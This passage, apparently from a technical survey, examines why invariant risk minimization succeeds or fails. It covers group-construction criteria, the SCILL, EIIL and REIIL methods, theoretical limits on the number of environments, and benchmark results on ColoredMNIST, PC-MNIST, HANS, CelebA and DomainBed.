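$$P(Y\mid h(X_{\text{sp}}),g)=P(Y\mid h(X_{\text{sp}}),g')\quad\text{for all groups } g \text{ and } g',$$

then $h$ must be useless for predicting the label, which means $P(Y\mid h(X_{\text{sp}}))=P(Y)$. If a useful $h$ passes this test, it looks just like an invariant feature. The best predictor that meets the invariance condition then uses $h$ as well as the truly invariant features, and it can fail when the relation between $h$ and the label changes.

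The majority/minority split can violate this criterion when there are two spurious features. Chen and colleagues built the PC-MNIST dataset to show this, using the same digits and 25% label noise as ColoredMNIST. In the training images, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the position of a small black patch, in the top left or bottom right corner, agrees 70% of the time. In the test images, neither feature is related to the label.

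A model that uses only the spurious features follows colour whenever the two conflict, since colour is more reliable. It is right exactly when colour agrees with the label, so colour alone determines the majority and the minority. Among majority images with the patch that indicates label 1, the two labels occur in the ratio

$$\frac{P(Y=1)\times 0.9\times 0.7}{P(Y=0)\times 0.9\times 0.3}=\frac{0.7}{0.3}.$$

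In the minority, 0.1 replaces 0.9 in both lines and cancels as before. The patch therefore indicates the right label 70% of the time in both groups. Its penalty is zero, like the penalty for shape, so IRM's objective does not favour discarding it.

With these numbers, using the patch should do little harm to accuracy. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so the best predictor that combines shape and patch still follows shape when they conflict. If it could identify every digit, it would score 75% at test, with 87.5% confidence when shape and patch agree and 56% when they conflict. The patch could change more predictions for a real network, which can't identify every digit with certainty.

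Chen and colleagues compared IRM trained on the true majority/minority split with IRM trained on groups that meet both criteria, which were also built from the true spurious features. With settings chosen on held-out data from the test distribution, accuracy was 63.9% using the majority/minority split and 70.2% using the other groups. They attribute the difference to falsity exposure. However, the network trained on the majority/minority split scored 80.1% on held-out training data, where a predictor based on shape and patch would score 75%. It was probably still using colour even though the split exposes it, so the unexposed patch may not explain the whole difference.

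In some datasets, no division can expose the spurious feature. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports an experiment with two digit classes and two colours for each. One division had four environments, each with a single colour per class. Another had two environments, in which the two colours of each class appeared in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, although a baseline trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. A likely reason is that the two classes had no colours in common, in which case each colour would identify the class however the images were divided.

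### Matching the class proportions

The label balance criterion of Chen and colleagues requires the ratio of any two classes to be the same in every group. The reason follows from Bayes' rule. A predictor $f$ that ignores the spurious features has the same distribution of outputs for a given class in every group. For an output $a$, the odds of class $y$ against class $y'$ in group $g$ are then

$$\frac{P(y\mid f=a,g)}{P(y'\mid f=a,g)}=\frac{P(f=a\mid y)}{P(f=a\mid y')}\times\frac{P(y\mid g)}{P(y'\mid g)}.$$

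The first factor on the right is the same in every group, so the odds match only if the class ratios match. If the class ratios differ, a predictor that ignores the spurious features violates the invariance condition.

Dividing ColoredMNIST by colour alone makes shape appear unstable because the two groups have different class proportions. Label 1 makes up 85% of the red images and 15% of the green ones, so among images of high digits, the share with label 1 is about 94% for red and 35% for green. If each colour group is reweighted to give both labels equal weight, the share becomes 75% in both. This matters for papers that use "environment" to mean the background or another spurious attribute, because such environments usually have different class proportions.

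Chen and colleagues prove that the majority/minority split of ColoredMNIST meets both criteria, because the classes are equal in size and colour is equally reliable for both. Waterbirds nearly meets label balance, with about 3.3 landbirds for each waterbird in both the majority and the minority. CelebA does not come close to meeting it. If the majority is women with blond hair and men with other hair colours, it contains 2.9 non-blond people for each blond person, while the rest of the training set contains about 52 for each.

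Inferred groups can be unbalanced too. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Chen and colleagues divided it into two groups with EIIL, Creager and colleagues' method for inferring environments. The ratio of label 0 to label 1, two of MNLI's three labels, was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. No predictor that ignores the spurious features could satisfy the invariance condition across these groups.

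Label balance compares two classes only where both occur in both groups. Chen and colleagues' proof divides by the class probabilities, so it excludes any class missing from a group. Single-class groups therefore pass label balance automatically. They also pass falsity exposure. Groups with different labels have different label distributions whatever $h$ is, so no $h$ qualifies for the test. The four cells of label and colour meet both criteria, even though no representation can meet the invariance condition across them. The criteria are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and they do not rule out a division by class label.

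### SCILL

Chen and colleagues designed a method, SCILL, to meet both criteria. It starts from a reference model that should rely only on spurious features, and divides the training data by that model's output:

1. Start with all the training examples in one group.
2. Compare the reference model's outputs for the two classes within the group, using a two-sample $t$-test.
3. If the $t$-statistic exceeds a threshold, split the group at the median output and test each half in the same way.
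4. Stop when no group exceeds the threshold.

Within each final group, the reference model's output has little relation to the label. If the reference model fully captures the spurious features, no function of those features can predict the label within a group, so the groups satisfy falsity exposure. SCILL weights each example of class $y$ in group $g$ by $P(y)/P(y\mid g)$, so that every group has the same class proportions. It then trains on the weighted data with IRM or a similar penalty.

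The table compares SCILL with EIIL and ERM, using the IRM penalty for SCILL and EIIL. HANS is a test set for models trained on MNLI. In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words usually have the label "entailment", but that pattern does not hold in HANS. Reweighted selection assigns held-out training examples to the inferred groups and weights them like the training examples, so it needs no test data.

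| Test set | Data for choosing settings | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-MNIST | Held-out training data | 50.6% | 50.6% | 62.5% |
| PC-MNIST | Reweighted training data | – | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| PC-MNIST | Data from the test distribution | 54.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| HANS | Held-out training data | 64.9% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| HANS | Reweighted training data | – | 65.4% | 69.8% |
| HANS | Data from the test distribution | 64.9% | 66.4% | 68.7% |

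SCILL beats EIIL in every row. On PC-MNIST, the gap ranges from 4 to 16 percentage points depending on how the settings were chosen, so part of SCILL's advantage is that its groups also help with choosing settings.

The class weights are essential. Without them, SCILL's accuracy on PC-MNIST was between 50.9% and 53.5%, close to ERM's. Chen and colleagues also formed the groups from the true spurious features but deliberately misestimated the share of one class. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 65.4% when the estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, and to 59.4% when it was off by a factor of 2. But class weights alone were not enough. Adding them to EIIL's groups on MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS from 65.4% to 63.9%.

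The contribution of the invariance penalty is less clear. With perfect groups and exact class weights, the spurious features have no relation to the label anywhere in the weighted data, so ERM on those data would also learn to ignore them. The ablations remove the weights but not the penalty. On HANS, SCILL with the IRM penalty scored 69.1%. Chen and colleagues cite 69.2% under the same selection rule for product of experts, an older method that uses the same reference model to adjust the loss and has no groups.

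### When the true environments barely differ

The environments recorded with a dataset can be accurate but too similar for IRM. Mishra and Liu (2022) demonstrated this in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* with CBMNIST, which places MNIST digits on photographs from CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. They chose ten photographs and paired each digit class with one of them. The test set shares no combination of digit and background with the training set.

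The training data consist of two environments of 25,000 images each. About 1% of the images in one environment and 2% in the other have a shuffled background, meaning one of the eight backgrounds not paired with that digit in either training or testing. Only about 750 of the 50,000 images therefore break the link between digit and background.

With these true environments, IRM scored lower than ERM. Mishra and Liu then put all the shuffled images in one environment and the rest in the other. IRM's test accuracy rose substantially, although the images and their labels had not changed.

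In a two-class version of the problem, the regrouping could make the IRMv1 penalty on a background predictor roughly 19,000 times as large. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time in one environment and 98% in the other. At its best pooled confidence of 98.5%, its penalty is about 0.0009. If the regrouping puts all of its errors in one environment and all of its correct predictions in the other, the penalty rises to about 17. If each environment counts equally, the regrouping also raises the weight of the shuffled images in the loss from 1.5% to 50%.

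Giving each environment equal total weight may explain much of the gain. Mishra and Liu also trained an ordinary model on inferred environments with this weighting and no invariance penalty, and to their surprise, it matched IRM. They left explaining this result to future work.

People who do not know which images have shuffled backgrounds cannot regroup them by hand. EIIL may find these images, but only if its reference model relies heavily on the background. Mishra and Liu proposed REIIL, which makes the reference model more biased by repeating the inference step. It trains a model with ERM on all the data, uses it to infer two environments, and retrains the reference model on the larger environment alone. That environment should contain fewer shuffled images than the full data, so the new model should rely more on the background and divide the data more cleanly. Performance usually levelled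 off within nine rounds.

On CBMNIST, the share of shuffled images in the smaller environment rose with each round, and the reference model's accuracy on that environment fell. IRM trained on the final environments did better than ERM, EIIL, and IRM trained on the true environments. The results were similar in a harder variant, where the shuffled images of each digit all had the same alternative background. On ColoredMNIST, REIIL improved little on EIIL because the first reference model already relied almost entirely on colour. However, REIIL's results varied less between runs.

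The argument for repeating the step relies on a conjecture that the larger environment has a stronger spurious correlation than the data it came from. Mishra and Liu expect this when the spurious feature carries more information about the label than the invariant one. But in CBMNIST, the digit should predict the label at least as well as a background that matches it 98.5% of the time. The assumption about information makes more sense as a claim about which feature a network learns most easily.

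The conjecture did not help when the reference model was not biased enough at the start. In a third variant, 10% of the backgrounds in one environment and 20% in the other were shuffled. This gave ERM enough varied examples to learn the digits, and it had the highest test accuracy. REIIL did better than EIIL, but both did worse than IRM with the true environments.

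## Why training can fail even with true environment labels

A model trained on correct environment labels can still rely on spurious features. There may be too few environments, or the labels may cover only one of several spurious features, and more labels can help in both cases. The IRMv1 penalty may also allow predictors that the original IRM problem excludes, and training may overfit or end at a poor solution. More labels do not help with these problems.

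### Too few environments

Two environments are enough in ColoredMNIST, where colour is the only spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs when there are more. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the features are Gaussian:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

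The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment. The mean and variance of the $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$. The learner sees only a combination of the two, $x=f(z_c,z_e)$. It has unlimited data from each of $E$ correctly labelled environments, so neither sampling noise nor wrong environment labels can cause a failure.

When $f$ and the representation are linear, there is a sharp threshold at $E=d_e$. If $E>d_e$, then, apart from degenerate cases, every useful representation that meets IRM's constraint contains only invariant features. If $E\le d_e$ and the mean vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features meets the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor. The optimal solution to the IRM problem then relies on spurious features.

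The proof combines the spurious features into a single feature that looks stable across the training environments. When $E\le d_e$, there is a direction $p$ and a constant $\tilde\mu$ such that $p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. The best coefficient for a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the best coefficient for $p^\top z_e$ is $2\tilde\mu$ in all of them.

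For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1, with means 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in the other. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has mean 4 in both environments. Suppose there is also an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and the classes are equal in size. The invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy in any environment. Adding the sum raises accuracy to 99.9% in both training environments, so IRM selects the combination. If the spurious features have means −3 and −1 at test time, the combination's accuracy falls to 1.0%. A third training environment where they have means 2 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because its mean there is 3.

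Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have far more spurious dimensions than there are environments. They prove that when $E\le d_e$, a predictor using only spurious features can meet the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant one, if the stable-looking combination is informative enough. In the example above, the sum alone is 99.8% accurate in training.

In ColoredMNIST, a third environment should add little. Zhang and colleagues trained IRMv1 on two environments, where colour agreed with the label 90% and 85% of the time, and then added a third with 80% agreement. Average test accuracy was 67.4% with two environments and 67.1% with three.

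Even when the environments identify every invariant feature, IRM can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features that are each invariant alone but not together, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. The predictor based on the first feature has a square loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second predictor's loss is $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second feature, although its loss rises to almost 0.50 in other environments. The difference in loss is small in this example, but neither better labels nor better optimisation would remove it.

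### Invariant only near the training data

For non-linear models, having more environments than spurious dimensions is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a predictor that behaves differently near the training data and far from it:

1. Draw balls around the mean spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
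2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features and predict as the best invariant predictor would.
3. Outside the balls, use all the features and predict as ERM would.

When the spurious features have variance 1, the expected share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, this is about 4 examples in a million. The penalty is at most proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly with the number of dimensions, so it is almost zero. The loss can also be slightly lower than that of the truly invariant predictor, because ERM does better on the few examples outside the balls.

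In a test environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious features also point strongly enough to the wrong label in that environment, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks rapidly as the test mean gets farther from the training means. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on the variance of the loss across environments.

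The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but it does not show that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn to switch its behaviour at the edge of the training data, where it has almost no examples. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. In ColoredMNIST, the test images have the same two colours as the training images, so the network cannot use colour to detect a new environment. The result is more worrying for photographs, where a new environment may have backgrounds unlike any in training.

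Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered the space of possible environments, ERM or robust optimisation should work as well as IRM. But training environments can cover every feature value without covering every possible correlation. The ColoredMNIST training environments, for example, contain both colours but no reversed correlation between colour and label, and in the original experiment IRMv1 scored about 50 percentage points higher than ERM at test.

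### Predictors that the IRMv1 penalty wrongly accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a version of the two-bit ColoredMNIST problem where IRMv1 does worse than ERM because the IRMv1 penalty differs from the full invariance condition. In this version, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% at test.

The table gives their solutions for the square loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$. Each output is in the direction that shape indicates. As the penalty weight grows, IRMv1 approaches the "IRMv1 limit", which is the zero-penalty predictor with the lowest training loss.

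| Predictor | Output when shape and colour agree | Output when they conflict | Loss, 80% environment | Loss, 75% environment | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 limit | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM's output does not depend on colour. When the colour changes, ERM's output changes by 0.49 and the IRMv1 limit's output changes by 0.66. Raising the penalty weight therefore makes the predictor rely more on colour.

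The penalty does not detect this because two errors cancel. In the 80% environment, the average label in the direction of shape is 0.946 when the features agree and 0.385 when they conflict. The IRMv1 limit outputs 0.956 and 0.294, so it is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. These errors contribute about +0.007 and −0.007 to the derivative. In the 75% environment, the contributions are about +0.018 and −0.018.

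A short calculation shows when this can happen. Let $a$ be the output when the features agree, $b$ the output when they conflict, and $\alpha$ the share of labels that shape gets wrong. Setting the derivative to zero in two different environments leaves the shape predictor, the zero predictor, and any solutions of

$$a+b=\frac{1}{1-2\alpha},\qquad a^2+b^2=1.$$

When shape is right more than half the time, these equations have solutions with $a\neq b$ only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. The original ColoredMNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, so it does not have this problem. The rate at which colour agrees with the label does not appear in the equations, so adding environments of the same kind cannot exclude the bad solution. This solution has a lower IRMv1 loss than the shape predictor as long as colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in every training environment.

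The failure affects confidence but not accuracy. All three trained predictors follow shape whenever the features conflict, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. Accuracy could suffer more with a real network, which sometimes misreads the digit.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks with 100 random choices of settings and training data. On the original ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the counterexample, their losses were about equal. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed the greyscale image and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

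### Sampling noise, optimisation and overfitting

Kamath and colleagues illustrate the danger of sampling noise with three environments where shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour does so 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. To imitate the noise, they shifted these rates by at most half a percentage point. Requiring zero penalty gave the shape predictor with the exact rates but a predictor that always outputs zero with the shifted rates. IRMv1 behaved almost the same on both sets of environments when the penalty weight was small, but as the weight grew, it switched abruptly to the constant zero predictor on the shifted environments. A very large penalty weight can therefore make IRMv1 discard shape, the feature it should keep.

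The optimiser also matters. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two ways of training IRMv1, labelled PM and ALM (presumably the penalty method and the augmented Lagrangian method). The table gives losses on one of the paper's versions of ColoredMNIST.

| Method | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| ERM | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, PM | 0.69 | 0.69 |
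| IRMv1, ALM | 0.17 | 0.47 |

A predictor that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the PM run had probably collapsed to a constant. With ALM, the training loss was below the oracle's but the test loss was almost twice as high, which suggests the network still used colour. On another version of the dataset, both ways of training IRMv1 gave a test loss of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the oracle. The paper's alternative objective, trained with ALM, reached 0.29 on the first version and 0.64 on the second.

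Overfitting can bring the penalty close to zero. Suppose a network memorises every training image and outputs $+c$ or $-c$ with the correct sign. The derivative in each environment is then $-c/(1+e^{c})$, which approaches zero as $c$ grows. At $c=10$, its square is about 0.0000002 whichever features the network uses, whereas the squares for the colour predictor in the original environments add up to 0.015. GroupDRO with standard settings failed on CelebA for a similar reason.

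Large networks can memorise more easily and seem harder to train with IRM. When Zhang and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their ColoredMNIST network beyond the usual 390 units, nearly all the IRM variants became less accurate. BIRM, a Bayesian version, and SparseIRM, which trains a sparse network, were less affected.

### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with IRMv1, six other IRM variants and a new method of their own on seven datasets, averaging results over ten runs. Earlier ColoredMNIST experiments had used all 50,000 training images at every step. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this trapped the networks in poor solutions, because they had no random variation between batches to help them escape.

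Batches of about 1,000 images improved all seven existing IRM variants on ColoredMNIST, raising their mean accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training reached at most 67.6%. The smaller batches also narrowed the gap between the best and worst variants from 2.5 to 1.1 percentage points, so some of the apparent differences between variants may have come from the batch size.

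However, Zhang and colleagues tuned the penalty weight, learning rate and warm-up period for the small-batch runs but kept the original settings for the full-batch runs, so some of the small-batch gain may come from tuning. Even with tuning, the best of the seven variants scored 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for a network trained on greyscale images.

They also questioned the usual practice of testing in a single environment, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. There, IRM Games (Ahuja and colleagues' method with one classifier per environment) outperformed Fishr (which penalises differences in gradients between environments), and Fishr outperformed IRMv1. The order reversed in environments where colour agreed with the label more than 60% of the time. A network that had learned to predict slightly against the colour would do well in the usual test environment, although it would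 not be invariant.

Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged over 19 test environments, with colour agreement ranging from 5% to 95%, and measured the gap between the best and worst. With full batches, the gap was 3.4 percentage points for IRMv1, 8.8 for IRM Games and 90.7 for ERM. Small batches reduced the gap to 2.0 for IRMv1 and 1.7 for IRM Games.

The proposed method, BLOC-IRM, also gives each environment its own classifier, but averages the classifiers into one and penalises the gradient of each environment's loss at that average. It reached 69.5% on ColoredMNIST with a gap of 1.0 point. This improves on the other variants but closes only a small part of the distance between them and the greyscale network.

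### Labels for only some of the spurious features

A dataset can have accurate labels for one spurious feature and none for the others. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduces Biased MNIST to study this case. Each image is a 3×3 grid with the target digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. Seven attributes, such as background colour and texture, each match the digit class in 70% of the training images. In the test images, they each match 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten possible values.

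Shrestha and colleagues gave several methods the true labels for one attribute at a time. They measured unbiased accuracy, which gives every group equal weight. IRMv1 scored 38.0% with background colour labelled, compared with 42.0% for standard training without attribute labels. IRMv1 averaged 38.7% across the seven choices of labelled attribute.

The table shows how much each method relied on each attribute when only background colour was labelled. Each number is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between images where the attribute matches the digit class and images where it does not. Group upweighting divides each image's loss by the size of its group.

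| Attribute | Standard training | IRMv1 | Group upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour (labelled) | 31.2 | 31.0 | 3.1 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 33.4 | 34.5 |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 30.6 | 29.2 |

When only background colour was labelled, group upweighting almost removed reliance on it, but reliance on five of the six unlabelled attributes increased. Its unbiased accuracy was 39.0%, lower than that of standard training.

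IRMv1 relied on the labelled background as much as standard training did, so partial labels do not explain its result. Labelling all seven attributes lowered its accuracy further, to 21.8%. A more likely explanation is that Shrestha and colleagues treated every combination of digit class and labelled attribute as a separate environment, so each environment contained only one class. Any representation that correctly identifies the class of every training image then meets the full invariance condition, even if it relies partly on spurious features. With all seven attributes labelled, there are also far more possible combinations than training images. The penalty probably had little influence, because Shrestha and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.01 for this dataset, compared with the 1,000,000 that Zhang and colleagues used on ColoredMNIST.

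IRMv1 did no better on CelebA, where the four groups cover the main spurious attribute but again contain one class each. Its unbiased accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 80.3% for standard training and 88.5% for GroupDRO. On blond men, the smallest group, IRMv1 scored 40.6%, standard training 42.8% and GroupDRO 80.0%. These results come from single runs, but the gap between GroupDRO and the other two methods is large.

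IRMv1 did best when the environments mixed the classes. Shrestha and colleagues divided GQA-OOD, a dataset of questions about images, into two environments by whether the answer was common or rare for that type of question. IRMv1 averaged 47.2% over common and rare answers, the highest score of any method, compared with 44.8% for standard training. It fell to 33.8% when they instead used 133,328 narrow question categories as environments. The labels were accurate both times, but the finer division left very few examples in most environments.

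### Comparisons with ordinary training

The best-known evidence against methods like IRM comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a common testbed for training on several labelled environments and testing on a new one. Its first version had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and GroupDRO. Each algorithm got 20 random hyperparameter settings for each test environment and the same three model-selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

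"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all the datasets. On PACS, whose environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method the paper cites. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the figures were 77.4% and 75.9%. Most earlier work on these two datasets had used a smaller network, so the gains may partly reflect the larger one. The comparison within DomainBed avoids this problem because the algorithms share the same networks and search budget.

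Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that in ColoredMNIST, the relation between image and label changes from one environment to another. In the other six datasets, the environments change what the images look like, but probably not which label an image should have. For example, a cartoon of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". IRM may help little when the environments do not expose a misleading correlation, even if the environment labels are accurate.

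Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results fit this explanation. The table compares average accuracy for ERM, IRMv1 and BLOC-IRM on five datasets. CIFAR-MNIST pairs photographs of birds and planes with digits, and Colored-Object gives objects misleading colours. The CelebA task here is to recognise smiling, with hair colour as the spurious attribute.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
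| Colored-Object | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

On the two datasets with artificial correlations, IRMv1 beat ERM by more than 20 percentage points. On the other three, the difference was about one point or less. Six of the seven existing variants scored below ERM on PACS, and five did on VLCS. BLOC-IRM beat ERM on both, but by only 0.4 points. For these two datasets, Zhang and colleagues averaged over all four environments, including the three used for training, so their results are weaker evidence of performance in a new environment than DomainBed's.

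## How environments are inferred when no labels are given

Most methods for environment discovery start with a reference model, usually an ordinary network trained on the pooled data. If this model relies on a spurious feature, it tends to be right when the feature agrees with the label and wrong when it doesn't. Its errors then approximate the majority/minority split without labels for that feature. If the model has learned the invariant feature instead, its errors no longer approximate this split. The methods differ mainly in how they try to obtain a reference model that relies on the spurious feature.

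### EIIL step by step

EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, uses the IRMv1 penalty in reverse. IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the model to make the penalty small. EIIL keeps the reference model fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty large. It has five steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data with ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a random probability $q_i$ of belonging to environment 1. Its probability of belonging to environment 2 is $1-q_i$.
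3. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent until the penalty stops growing.
4. Assign each example to an environment at random, using its final probability.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments with IRM, GroupDRO or a similar objective.

Write $q_i(1)=q_i$ and $q_i(2)=1-q_i$. The quantity that EIIL maximises in step 3 is

$$\sum_{e=1}^{2}\left|\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right|.$$

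This objective is the IRMv1 penalty with probabilities instead of environment labels and absolute values instead of squares. The assignments have to be probabilities so that they can change smoothly during gradient ascent. The objective omits the average loss because the only aim is to violate invariance as much as possible.

EIIL learns each probability as a separate parameter rather than computing it from the image, so it needs 50,000 of them for ColoredMNIST. For the same reason, it cannot assign an environment to an image outside the training set.

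On ColoredMNIST, the search took 10,000 steps, ten times as many as training the reference model. Ten runs of EIIL took 6.6 minutes in total, compared with 2.2 minutes for IRM. On Waterbirds, where training the network takes hours, the reference model and the search added only 0.4% to the training time. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but this didn't help.

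### An example with eight images

In an invented example of eight images in the style of ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the label in six images and disagrees in two. The reference model uses only colour, and outputs logits of +1.099 for red and −1.099 for green. These correspond to 75% confidence, which matches the model's accuracy.

With labels coded as 0 and 1, an image with output $f_i$ contributes $f_i\,(s(f_i)-y_i)$ to the derivative, where $s$ is the sigmoid function. This contribution is $1.099\times(0.75-1)\approx-0.275$ for a red image with label 1 and $1.099\times 0.75\approx 0.824$ for a red image with label 0.

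| Image | Colour | Label | Contribution | Starting $q_i$ | Final $q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1 | −0.275 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | red | 1 | −0.275 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | red | 1 | −0.275 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | green | 0 | −0.275 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | green | 0 | −0.275 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 6 | green | 0 | −0.275 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | red | 0 | +0.824 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | green | 1 | +0.824 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, the weighted contributions in environment 1 add up to about −0.082, and dividing by eight gives a derivative of −0.010. The contributions of all eight images add up to zero, so the derivative in environment 2 is +0.010.

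Gradient ascent makes the negative derivative more negative by raising $q_i$ for images 1 to 6 and lowering it for images 7 and 8. At the end, the derivatives are −0.206 and +0.206, and their absolute values sum to 0.412, twenty times the starting value. Environment 1 contains the images whose colour agrees with the label, and environment 2 contains the other two. With different starting values, the environments might swap numbers, but the division would be the same. If every $q_i$ started at exactly 0.5, both derivatives would be zero and gradient ascent would have no direction in which to move the values.

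Dividing the eight images by label would make the objective zero, just as it makes the IRMv1 penalty zero on ColoredMNIST.

For any two-class model with a single output, an example contributes a negative amount if the model classifies it correctly and a positive amount if it does not. The sum of absolute values is largest when one environment contains all the negative contributions and the other contains all the positive ones. The best division under this formula therefore separates the reference model's correct predictions from its errors, whatever features the model uses.

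The experiments fit this calculation. Creager and colleagues tested a simpler procedure that bins examples by the reference model's output and then splits each bin by label. On ColoredMNIST, this amounted to separating the examples the reference model got right from those it got wrong. IRM reached 69.0% using the resulting environments, compared with 68.4% using those from the gradient search.

An ablation on census records measured the effects of the inferred environments and the IRM penalty separately. Race and sex predict income in the training data, but the relation reverses at test. IRM with randomly assigned environments scored 17.6%. With inferred environments but no penalty, accuracy was 69.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the data into the inferred environments and the extra weight this gives to examples in the smaller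 one. Creager and colleagues chose the settings using test data, so these accuracies are probably optimistic.

### The reference model has to be wrong in the right way

ColoredMNIST makes it easy to control what the reference model learns. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training images, while the reliability of shape depends on how many labels are flipped. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels and compared EIIL with ERM and with IRM trained on the original environments.

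| Share of labels flipped | Feature that the reference model mainly learns | Test accuracy of EIIL |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Colour | Equal to or higher than IRM |
| 10% to 20% | Probably a mixture | Between ERM and IRM |
| Below 10% | Shape | Poor, while ERM does well |

In theory, the change should come at 15%, where shape and colour predict the label equally well. Real networks learn a mixture of both features around that point, which would explain the wide middle range.

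When 5% of labels are flipped, a reference model that uses shape is wrong on exactly the images with flipped labels. EIIL puts these images in a separate environment, so the environments are divided by whether shape agrees with the label. IRM trained on these environments favours colour.

To check that the reference model was responsible, Creager and colleagues replaced it with a hand-coded predictor that used only colour. EIIL then did well at every noise level.

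Creager and colleagues found the same dependence on the reference model in a regression where the target has a cause and an effect among the inputs, much like the example Arjovsky and colleagues used. ERM relied heavily on the effect, which made it a good reference model. With the environments EIIL inferred from it, the squared error in the causal coefficients was 0.15, compared with 0.67 for IRM with the original environments and 0.83 for ERM. They then built reference models that mixed the two inputs in different proportions. EIIL found useful environments only when the reference model relied mostly on the effect.

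High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a reference model. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing one whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, which requires some knowledge of that shift. Mishra and Liu's method, REIIL, instead repeats the inference to make the reference model more biased.

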